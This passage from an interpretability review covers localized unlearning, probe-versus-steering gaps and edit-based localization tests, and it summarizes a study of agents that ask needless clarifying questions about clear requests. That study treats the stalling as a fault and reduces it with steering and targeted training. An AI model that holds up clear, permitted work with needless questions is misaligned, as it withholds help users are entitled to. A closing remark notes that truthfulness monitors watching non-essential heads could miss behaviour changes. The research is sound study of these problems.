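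Unlearning gave a more mixed result. The researchers tried to remove either hazardous biology knowledge, which they tested with WMDP-Bio, or the skill of induction. Forget efficacy is one minus the accuracy on what the model should forget, and retained accuracy is the accuracy on OpenBookQA:

| Trained components | Biology: forget efficacy | Biology: retained accuracy | Induction: forget efficacy | Induction: retained accuracy |
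|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Localized | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

On the induction skill, training only the localized components beat full training by 0.082 in forget efficacy, while training random components beat it by 0.079. On the biology knowledge task, the gains were 0.051 and 0.031. Localization therefore contributed 0.003 on induction and 0.020 on biology. It also preserved slightly more accuracy than random choice on both tasks, though full training preserved the most on biology.

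The researchers attribute the contrast to circuit movement. Knowledge tasks depend more on MLP blocks, which move less, so a circuit found before training is still fairly accurate afterwards. They call this success of localization an "illusion of effectiveness". That seems too harsh if the advantage is real, because someone who wants to remove knowledge can use it whatever its cause. They say results varied little across five seeds, but a difference of 0.02 on one dataset is weak evidence for a theory about knowledge and skills. A model that guesses on four-option questions has a forget efficacy of about 0.75, so there was also little room for a larger gain.

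Chen and colleagues tested this explanation more directly. They trained the whole model on arithmetic, found the circuit in the trained model, and used that circuit instead of the original one to choose which components to train. This substantially improved accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA, which fits the idea that the original circuit was out of date. However, the result comes from one task, and the method doesn't save any work because it requires full training before restricted training can begin.

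A score that predicts the effects of training would be more practical. Chen and colleagues suggest using gradients, which also determine how training changes the weights. Circuits found with a gradient estimate changed less than circuits found by two other methods. They also gave the best accuracy on the pronoun task (91%, against 88% and 84%), but on arithmetic their 73% fell between the other methods' 71% and 74%. A gradient score also did well in Datta and colleagues' fact edits.

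Some of the same researchers have since become more doubtful about freezing components at all. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* that a model stores far more features than its vectors have dimensions, so each weight serves several features. Freezing the neurons that seem irrelevant to a task therefore can't fully separate the task from everything else. On this view, restricting training to a circuit would have limited value even if the circuit were up to date.

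### Five models that ask needless questions

Zavattari and colleagues combined probing, steering and restricted training in the same models, the agents described earlier that ask which item the user means even when only one fits. A typical request was "Ship the Sam draft now", followed by three items. Each scenario had a twin with the same request but different items, so that the request was clear in one and ambiguous in the other. In place of a human supervisor, a fixed rule marked every needless question and supplied the correct action. The researchers used these labels to train probes and to find the direction that controls the decision to ask or act.

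Steering strongly along this direction turned most needless questions into actions, but the layer where this worked varied by model, from 55% to 81% of the way through the network. Researchers therefore could not have copied the site from one model to another.

Qwen, gemma, OLMo and Nemo asked needless questions even though a probe could detect from their activations that the request was clear. Setting this representation to "clear" removed almost none of the questions. Pushing it towards "ambiguous" when the model was about to act was just as ineffective, producing no questions in 13 cases in Qwen and one in 12 cases in gemma. Phi-4 asked far fewer needless questions, on 36% of clear requests, and its activations were much closer to the probe's boundary when it did. It may ask because it is less sure whether a request is clear, in which case a better representation of the request could help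 it but not the other four families.

#### Steering without changing weights

The researchers built a steering method that intervened only when one probe classified the request as clear and another detected that the model was about to ask a question. On 200 new scenarios in Qwen, total failures in three runs fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. Only two to four of about 93 legitimate questions disappeared. Telling the model in its prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made the supervisor intervene more often in every run.

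In Gemma, a "style" direction worked better than the direction found from the supervisor's labels. The style direction came from comparing activations under instructions to always ask with activations under instructions to never ask. A mild push along it turned all 76 needless questions into actions, compared with 9 for the label direction. In Qwen, the label direction worked better, turning 15 of 74 questions into actions compared with 5 for the style direction. So the direction that best predicted the decision was not always the best one to push.

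Gemma's individual features showed the same gap. Ten of them predicted the decision about as well as the probe, but setting all ten to values typical of acting changed only 7 of 78 decisions.

#### Training the band around the causal site

To make the change permanent, Zavattari and colleagues trained LoRA matrices on the supervisor's corrections and the model's own good replies. They trained only a band of layers around the causal site in one version and all layers in another. Each version had to meet four criteria: at least halve the supervisor's interventions, at least halve a measure of the supervisor's total workload, lose at most 10 of about 100 legitimate questions, and lose at most 5 points on a test of other abilities.

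| Model | Depth of causal site | Overlap of decision and style directions | Band only: runs passed | All layers: runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 0.12 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 0.52 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 0.07 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 0.42 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 0.21 to 0.52 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Nemo is the clearest case of strong causal control followed by a failed edit. Steering changed 95% of its needless questions, but training the band eliminated between 51 and 92 legitimate ones. Gemma stopped asking questions altogether.

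The other verdicts were closer. The limit was 10 lost legitimate questions. Training all layers in Qwen lost 14, 11 and 12, and training the band in OLMo lost 15, 12 and 12. All six would have passed this criterion if the limit had been 15. Training all layers in Qwen also made the model repeat questions the user had already answered, in 9 to 15 of 100 cases.

The experiment also lacks a random-site control. In Qwen, training the band involved 3.3 million parameters, while training all layers involved 15 million. Training eight layers elsewhere would show whether the causal site mattered or whether training fewer parameters was enough, as it was for arithmetic in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

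#### Two predictions that failed

After the results for Qwen and gemma, the researchers wrote down a rule that restricted training should succeed if the decision direction overlapped little with the style direction, as in Qwen, and fail if they overlapped a lot, as in gemma. OLMo had the smallest overlap of all, so the rule predicted that training the band would pass and training all layers would fail, but training the band failed and training all layers passed.

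In the analysis they used at the time, OLMo's causal site peaked at 53% of the network's depth, much earlier than in Qwen and gemma. They therefore revised their rule to predict that a site near the middle would lead to a loss of legitimate questions, perhaps because later layers could undo the edit. Both rules correctly predicted that Nemo would fail. For Phi-4, the original rule predicted a pass, but the revised rule predicted a loss of legitimate questions.

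In the first run on Phi-4, both were wrong. The model lost 9 legitimate questions, which was within the limit, but the supervisor's workload fell by just 28%. The researchers had decided in advance to stop making rules if their existing ones failed, so they stopped.

Later runs make the verdict on the revised rule less certain. In the second run, Phi-4 failed by losing 11 legitimate questions, one more than allowed, as the revised rule had predicted. In the third, it passed every criterion, as the original rule had predicted. The original rule is still in doubt because it clearly failed on OLMo, but Phi-4's results vary too much to show whether the revised rule is right. Part of that variation comes from the workload measure, which includes the time the supervisor spends watching. Since Phi-4 already needed few interventions, even a good edit could reduce its workload only slowly. Its total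 failures fell by 64%, 61% and 91% in the three runs.

#### Two capacity thresholds

Gemma may have failed more because of the band's width than its position. When the researchers trained only three of Gemma's 26 layers, the model could not learn the corrections. With 8 to 12 layers, it learned them, but by never asking, even when a request was ambiguous. It learned to act on clear requests and keep asking about ambiguous ones only when they trained 18 layers. Gemma needed considerably more trainable layers to learn when the correction applied than to learn the correction itself.

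Restricted training can therefore fail when the band it updates is wide enough to remove the unwanted behaviour but too narrow to preserve the legitimate version of it. Gemma's edit would have received a perfect score on a test that counted only needless questions.

The thresholds differ between models, and nobody has established why. Updating 8 of Qwen's 36 layers was enough to produce the conditional policy, though three were too few. Gemma required updates to 69% of its layers, which is hardly a localized edit. Testing the same numbers of layers at other positions would separate the effect of capacity from the effect of location.

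These results come from a very small environment, and only 5 of 13 candidate families qualified for the study. Human annotators agreed closely with the rule used to judge the agents, but one of the two annotators was the paper's first author. Zavattari and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to agents doing real work. Five models are enough to refute the idea that strong causal control guarantees a good edit, but far too few to find out what does predict one.

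An early finding in the project also showed the risk of looking inside the model too soon. The researchers had originally planned to study agents that repeated a question after the user had answered it, which three models did in 45% to 67% of episodes. In the two models they tested further, the repetition stopped completely once the prompt included the agent's earlier question. The agents had repeated the question because it was missing from the prompt, so there was no fault in the weights to locate.

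## Does being able to read a concept mean being able to change it?

Zavattari and colleagues found a direction in the activations that showed whether a request was clear, but steering along it hardly changed what the models did. Several other groups have compared how well a direction detects a concept with how well it controls the output. In these experiments the site is a direction, the localization score is how well it detects the concept, and the intervention is steering, so the results bear only indirectly on editing.

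### Probes and sparse features

A linear probe scores an activation vector $h$ by its product with a learned vector $w$. To find $w$, researchers collect texts with and without the concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and choose the $w$ whose scores $w^\top h$ best separate them. They usually report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. To steer with the same direction, they add a multiple of it while the model runs:

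$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w$$

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak features to zero, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds. Researchers steer by raising $z_i$. They usually decide which feature stands for "coffee" by looking at the texts that activate each feature most. The label therefore describes the model's input, although steering is meant to change its output.

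### A perfect probe that changes nothing

Suppose that an activation has just two coordinates. Let $y$ be 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and let $n$ be something unrelated to sentiment, such as the length of the review, with an average of zero:

$$h_1 = y + n, \qquad h_2 = n$$

The probe $w = (1, -1)$ computes $h_1 - h_2 = y$ and separates the reviews perfectly. The first coordinate alone has an AUROC of only 0.76 if $n$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The second coordinate contains no information about sentiment by itself, but subtracting it from the first cancels the noise.

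Now suppose the later layers use only the sum $h_1 + h_2$. Steering along $(1, -1)$ raises one coordinate and lowers the other by the same amount, so the sum and the output stay the same. Steering along $(1, 0)$, the direction from the average negative review to the average positive one, does change the sum, so it is the better direction for steering even though it is the worse detector.

More generally, if the behaviour depends on $u^\top h$ for some vector $u$, then a push of size $\alpha$ along $w$ changes it by $\alpha\,u^\top w$. How well $w$ separates the classes depends on

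$$\frac{w^\top \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. This expression doesn't contain $u$. A probe's accuracy therefore can't reveal whether later layers use its direction, however many labelled texts researchers collect. *Representation Without Control* uses the word "epiphenomenal" for variables that are readable but have no causal effect on the output.

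Detection and control could still be correlated in practice, since training presumably favours layers that use the information available to them. Only experiments can show how strong the correlation is.

### The predict/control discrepancy

By 2024 several groups had reported that the best direction for predicting a behaviour was not the best one for steering it. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, named this the predict/control discrepancy and suggested one way it could arise. Suppose an attention layer copies information from the previous token after transforming it with a matrix $A$:

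$$h_i' = h_i + A h_{i-1}$$

If $v$ is the direction for toxic content, the new activation can contain $v$ because the current word is toxic, or $Av$ because the previous word was. Researchers who train a probe on the last token of each prompt, which may be a harmless function word, could find $Av$. But the next word might depend mostly on $v$, and the best steering direction would then be some other mixture of $v$ and $Av$. Wattenberg and Viégas call this analysis speculative.

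A probe can also detect something other than what it is labelled as detecting. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on the token just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate in its reasoning. The probes could predict that candidate 96.6% of the time, but the model's final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. With another model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to predict than the candidate.

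Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) proposed judging interpretability methods by intervention in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*. They tried to make four models mention ten simple topics, such as coffee or yoga, in reply to 210 open-ended prompts. They measured how often the topic appeared for a given size of change to the activations, and whether the text still made sense.

The probes reached 100% accuracy on every topic in every model, but steering with them took much larger changes than steering with the logit lens. The logit lens takes its directions from the matrix that turns activations into word scores. The test favors this method because success means that a particular word appears, and the logit lens picks the direction tied to that word. Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than all the interpretability methods. Since every probe had the same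 perfect score, the scores could not have predicted which topics would be easy to steer.

### Forty-eight tests of one direction

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) asked when in training a readable direction starts to control the output. The study used Pythia, a family of open models from 2023 with published checkpoints from throughout training. It tested eight checkpoints at each of six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The four families of tasks were a plain contrast between answers, the same contrast with distracting cues, answers that go against the model's usual predictions, and interference from related but wrong patterns.

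For each combination, Xun trained a probe and then added its direction, scaled to length 1, at the site where the probe read it. The answer score $s(x)$ is the logit of the designated answer minus the highest logit of any other token. The effect of steering is the average change in this score,

$$e(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x^{(\alpha)}) - s(x^{(0)})\right]$$

where $x^{(\alpha)}$ means that the model processes prompt $x$ with a push of size $\alpha$. Xun made equally large pushes in random directions at the same site and expressed the effect relative to theirs:

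$$z_e = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{null}}}{\sigma_{\text{null}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{null}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{null}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random effects. This is the steering version of a random-site control.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in models of every size from the first checkpoint, 1,000 steps into training. Yet in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the effect of steering was within two standard deviations of the random average. In four of the other five, steering towards the answer made it less likely. In the fifth, the largest model at step 8,000, steering had a positive effect, but this was gone by step 16,000.

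With 48 independent tests, about two would fall outside this range by chance, so five is not many. The four negative results look less like chance because they all came from the first 2,000 steps.

The 12-billion-parameter model did learn to use information about the answer. The AUROC of its own answer score rose from 0.52 to 0.91 during training, but pushing along the probe's direction still had no detectable effect at the last checkpoint. Meanwhile, the typical size of the activations along that direction grew 57-fold. Much as in the two-coordinate example, the concept became more prominent in a direction that the output hardly depended on.

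In most of these models the direction never became causal, although the paper's subtitle refers to representations that "Become Readable Before They Become Causal". Xun's two planned tests of when controllability begins, one across model sizes and one across training, were both inconclusive.

The experiment tested only one kind of push at one site, and a method that learns its direction or acts on several layers might have worked. Xun found no effect at any strength tested, which makes it less likely that the pushes were merely too weak. But the pushes had fixed lengths, whereas many steering methods scale them to the length of the activation vector. The tasks were narrow contrasts between answers, and the models are small and old. A replication on OLMo-2 found smaller effects in the same direction, but it covered only two model sizes, and under the rules Xun had set beforehand, it could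 count as "weak" evidence at best.

Nearly every probe score was close to 1, so the study can't show how steering varies with the score, but it does show that an excellent score doesn't guarantee successful steering. Xun makes no claim about weight edits, for which Hase and colleagues had found a similarly weak link between localization scores and editing success on individual facts.

### Detection and steering on the same concepts

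Perhaps steering would have worked in another direction. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared methods for finding directions on 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The averages were:

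| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse feature with the best detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Sparse feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

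The first three methods are nearly tied on detection, but ReFT-r1 steers more than five times as well as the probe. Across all eight methods that use a direction, including two not in the table, the rank correlation between detection and steering is about 0.29, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight methods.

The two rows for sparse features give a cleaner comparison, because they use directions from the same autoencoders and differ only in how the feature was selected. Choosing the feature that best detects the concept in labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. Training a vector to steer doesn't guarantee good steering either, since the vector trained only for that had the worst steering score of all.

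A method can look better at steering just because it pushes harder. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoided this by comparing directions at the strength where each one disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. They also tested a whole range of directions between the probe and the difference between class averages:

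$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

The formula corrects strongly for variation within the classes when $\lambda$ is small, and $w_\lambda$ approaches $\Delta\mu$ as $\lambda$ grows. In the two-coordinate example, $w_\lambda$ moves from $(1, -1)$ to $(1, 0)$.

In current 8- to 12-billion-parameter models from three families, the best probes detected truthfulness and sentiment with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for $\Delta\mu$. But steering worked better along directions closer to $\Delta\mu$ for both concepts in all three models. When the researchers repeated the test at ten depths, this held in 59 of the 60 combinations of concept, model and depth.

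This matters more for some concepts than for others. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of $\Delta\mu$. For sentiment, it did about as well as $\Delta\mu$, and directions between the two did 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering.

Reading and steering also differ when researchers use a linear map to transfer a direction to another model. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, while $\Delta\mu$ kept 44% to 93% of its effect. Testing whether a transferred direction still detects a concept therefore cannot replace testing whether it still steers.

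Two other studies found similar gaps. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions. Steering along the direction with the strongest linear separation raised the main success measure from 0.132 to only 0.156, but steering along the average of four probes raised it to 0.530. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) compared layers in three multimodal models. The best layer for probing was anywhere from 29% to 100% of the way through the network, while the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74%. If that range holds up in other models, always steering somewhat past the middle would work better than choosing the layer by probe accuracy.

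The same paper proposes that steering works best at layers where the concept is readable and later layers can still respond to it. With two parameters fitted to each model, this rule identified the right layer in Qwen2.5-Omni but was off by nine layers in MiniCPM.

Some concepts that can be read can also be changed. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a direction in the activations that separates languages also reliably switched the output language in several model families. The best layer varied with the model and the language pair, so researchers would still have to search for it.

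*RAPTOR* (2026) reports near-perfect control from steering, defined as moving the probe's own output above 0.9999 or below 0.0001. Adding enough of $w$ to an activation always raises $w^\top h$, so steering would meet this definition even in the two-coordinate example, where the model's output doesn't change. The paper also reports better control of sentiment in generated text than a rival method, which is more relevant because it measures the model's output.

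### Scores that include the output

If a score has to reflect what later layers do, researchers can measure that directly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives every sparse feature two scores. Both start from $\ell$, the list of 20 tokens that the feature's direction favours most when multiplied by the model's output matrix.

The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, $T$, that are also in $\ell$:

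$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the feature. They take the token in $\ell$ that now ranks highest, with rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of size $V$, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

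In one example, a feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no recognizable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

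Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores occur mostly in the first half of the network, and high output scores in the last third. Researchers who choose features by what activates them will therefore often choose ones that have little effect on the output.

Arad and colleagues then steered Gemma-2 models and counted how many tokens from $\ell$ appeared in each generated text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference. Some of the gain comes from dropping features from early layers, but even among later layers the filter raised the average from about 0.8 to the same range.

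On AxBench, they report a two- to threefold improvement over the published results for sparse features. Part of that gain doesn't come from the filter, because their own unfiltered run already scored higher than the published results. Compared with that run, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The filter also removes the concepts attached to low-scoring features, whereas the published averages for other methods cover all the concepts. People can use the filter to find which concepts they can steer with a sparse feature, but it doesn't help them steer the rest.

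Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three models and tested whether the autoencoders whose features were easier to describe were also better for steering. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.30, which means that if we pick two of the autoencoders at random, the more interpretable one steers better about 65% of the time.

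They then ranked features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token. Choosing features this way improved steering by 52.5% compared with using Arad and colleagues' output score, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared. But they tried several groups of high-ranking features and kept the best group for each autoencoder, so some of the improvement may come from trial and error rather than from the ranking. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones to steer with.

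Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) provide the best evidence that features chosen for detecting a concept can also steer it. In *Steering LLMs?*, they matched single features of Gemma-2-9B to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline. Their procedure also used the output score, but they were surprised to find that leaving it out made only a modest difference, which suggests that detection was nearly enough in these cases.

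The results probably differ from AxBench's because the concepts were chosen differently. AxBench fixes the concepts in advance and looks for the best feature for each one, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concept-feature pairs that matched best. They also tuned the strength separately for each feature. Their result suggests that features with very clean labels tend to steer well, but it is less useful to someone who needs to control a particular behaviour and finds only a mediocre match.

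### A cheap proxy or a short trial

In medical terms, a probe's accuracy is a marker, while the output score is a surrogate endpoint, because researchers get it by briefly applying the treatment. The output score can therefore reflect what later layers do, and it also takes more computation. Researchers can compute input scores for all features together from one collection of texts, but each output score requires a separate run of the model, or about 16,000 runs for one of these autoencoders. A full test requires far more computation. Arad and colleagues generated 50 texts of up to 20 tokens for each feature, at several strengths.

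Like other surrogates, the output score can improve while the outcome gets worse. Amplifying the "hair" feature too strongly made the model repeat "hair" continually, so the effect on the intended token was very large but the text was useless. Arad and colleagues had to exclude amplification strengths that produced too many of the target tokens. A next-token score can't detect this problem, so someone still has to read or rate longer outputs before relying on a feature.

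A compromise is to estimate the effect of steering from gradients. If $g$ is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the activation, then $\alpha\,g^\top w$ estimates how much the score changes when $\alpha w$ is added to the activation, for small $\alpha$. One backward pass per prompt gives $g$, and with it an estimate for every direction at that site. In the two-coordinate example, $g$ is proportional to $(1, 1)$ and its product with the perfect probe is exactly zero, so the estimate would have shown that the direction was useless for steering before anyone tried it. As with knockouts, the estimate is less reliable for large changes, which steering often needs. It also applies to changes in activations, and Zavattari and colleagues' failed edits show that control over activations doesn't guarantee a good edit.

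## Does a successful edit confirm the localization?

Researchers also use interventions to test localizations. They choose a site with a localization method and intervene there. If the behaviour changes as expected, they conclude that the method found the right site. Hase and colleagues list fourteen papers that support a localization this way, including those that introduced knowledge neurons and ROME. Some of these tests change weights and others change only activations, but the reasoning is the same.

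### What one success is worth

Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the model produces the behaviour at this site, and let $E$ be the observation that an edit there works. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It is large only if an edit at the wrong site would probably have failed.

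ROME's average rewrite score in GPT-J is 99% at its usual layer and about 96% at most others. If we use these scores as rough probabilities of success at the right and the wrong site, the likelihood ratio for a successful edit is 0.99/0.96, or 1.03. A success should then raise confidence in the localization from 50% to 50.8%. A failure would be more informative, because its likelihood ratio is 0.01/0.04, which lowers confidence from 50% to 20%.

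It would take 72 independent successes to raise the probability that the localization is correct from 50% to 90%, and edits at the same layer with the same method are not independent. But if the edit worked at only a tenth of the wrong sites, a single success would raise the probability from 50% to 91%. A paper that reports only how well edits work at the favoured site therefore omits the success rate at other sites, which determines how strongly a success supports the localization.

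### The best possible edit at a random site

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, measured that missing number in a case where the localization looked convincing. They started from inference-time intervention, a steering method meant to make models more truthful. Their model was Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and their data came from TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

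The method trains a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. While the model writes, it adds a vector $\theta_h$ to the output of each selected head $h$. The vector points from the average false answer to the average true one. This changes the residual stream by

$$\alpha \sum_h W_h \theta_h$$

where $W_h$ is the matrix that carries the head's output into the stream and $\alpha$ is the strength.

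Wang and Veitch compared steering at the selected heads with steering at 16 random sets of 16 heads. They scored the model's answers by multiplying ratings for truthfulness and informativeness. Steering at the selected heads scored far higher ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), while steering at random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

This random-site control is flawed because the steering vectors come from the same activations as the probes. Where a probe can barely separate true from false answers, the vector is mostly noise, so the random heads may have done badly because they received bad vectors.

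A fairer test gives every site the best edit that researchers can find for it. Wang and Veitch searched for such edits with IPO, a training objective that developers normally use to align models with people's preferences. For each question $x_i$ with a true answer $y_i^+$ and a false answer $y_i^-$, it minimizes

$$\sum_i \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

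where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the edited one. The edited model has to favour the true answer more than the original did, by an amount that $\tau$ sets.

To confine the edit to chosen heads, they trained a rank-one weight change in each layer, which adds

$$(a^\top o) \sum_h W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream. Here $o$ is the combined output of all 32 heads in the layer, and $a$ and $b$ are trained vectors. The part $b_h$ takes the place of $\theta_h$, and they fixed it at zero for every head outside the chosen set. The product $a^\top o$ takes the place of the constant strength $\alpha$.

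With these edits, training only the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training all heads at once. But the random sets, which had done so badly before, often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five matched the result of training all heads, and none of those five had an accurate probe.

If 5 of 24 random heads work, then probably between about 70 and 430 of the model's 1,024 heads would. By the same calculation as for GPT-J, a successful edit at one chosen head would raise a 50% chance that the localization is correct to at most 83%. A very small site makes the test more demanding, but because five separate heads work equally well, none of them can be the only place to control truthfulness.

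The edits were less local than they sound because the procedure restricts $b$ but not $a$. The strength of an edit at one head can therefore still depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Information about truthfulness could come from the other heads, while the chosen head's output matrix only provides a way to write to the residual stream. When Wang and Veitch refer to fine-tuning the whole model, they also mean a rank-one change to the attention output matrices, not training every weight.

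A more basic objection to using the best possible edit is that it measures what training can make a site do, which may differ from what the site did before. Chang and colleagues made models memorize new sentences by training randomly chosen neurons, and training a random head to promote true answers may be similar. But the weaker steering vectors depend on a difference already present in the head's activations. The selected heads also kept a slight advantage when the model had to rank given answers instead of writing its own. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might be special for what the model "knows", though they don't consider this rigorous evidence.

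The experiment shows that a successful edit can be weak evidence that the edited site is special to the behaviour. If edits succeed equally often at right and wrong sites, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a success doesn't change the odds that the site is the right one. The experiment doesn't show that no behaviour is localized, and it covers only one broad behaviour in a small model from 2023.

Whether the edited heads are necessary for truthfulness matters more for monitoring it than for improving it. Any head that works will do for making answers more truthful. But if someone monitors truthfulness by watching a few heads that aren't necessary for it, the behaviour could change without any change in those heads.

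### A pathway that is normally silent

An intervention can also produce the expected behaviour by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied subspace patching, which copies one direction of an activation from one run into another. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a direction $v$ of length 1, researchers compute

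$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

If the model then answers B as though it had read A, the natural conclusion is that $v$ carries the relevant information.

Their smallest counterexample has one input $x$, three neurons and one output:

$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input. The first neuron varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

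Patching from the run with input 5 into the run with input 1, along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the neurons from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as for input 5, even though the third neuron hasn't changed. This happens because the disconnected neuron differs between the two runs, and patching along $v$ converts part of that difference into activity in the silent neuron.

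MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this can happen. Each block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its neuron activations have no effect on its output.

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on the sentence task with Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer. One direction was in the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the other was in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the right name's lead in logits, where more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average:

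| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches work. In the MLP block, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and patching the entire block slightly helps the right answer. A direction with a stronger effect exists even after the block's weights are replaced with random numbers, which can't contain anything the model learned.

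The same mechanism may explain why ROME works at almost every layer. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions along single directions, and the approximation was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. They don't object to editing a fact this way, since an edit is supposed to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the layer had stored the fact.

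### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as real features of networks that spread information over many neurons.

They mainly argue that the test also rejects good explanations. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron plainly carries the signal. But the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ has a disconnected part too, because raising the third neuron by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing that part leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along this direction raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

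That number depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. If that vector is rescaled to length 1, it has the full effect, but so does what remains of the misleading direction, because the toy network has a single output and so both have the same connected part. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect and the third neuron only 20%. The test therefore can't identify the right direction in the toy network with or without rescaling. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the two sites gave very different results.

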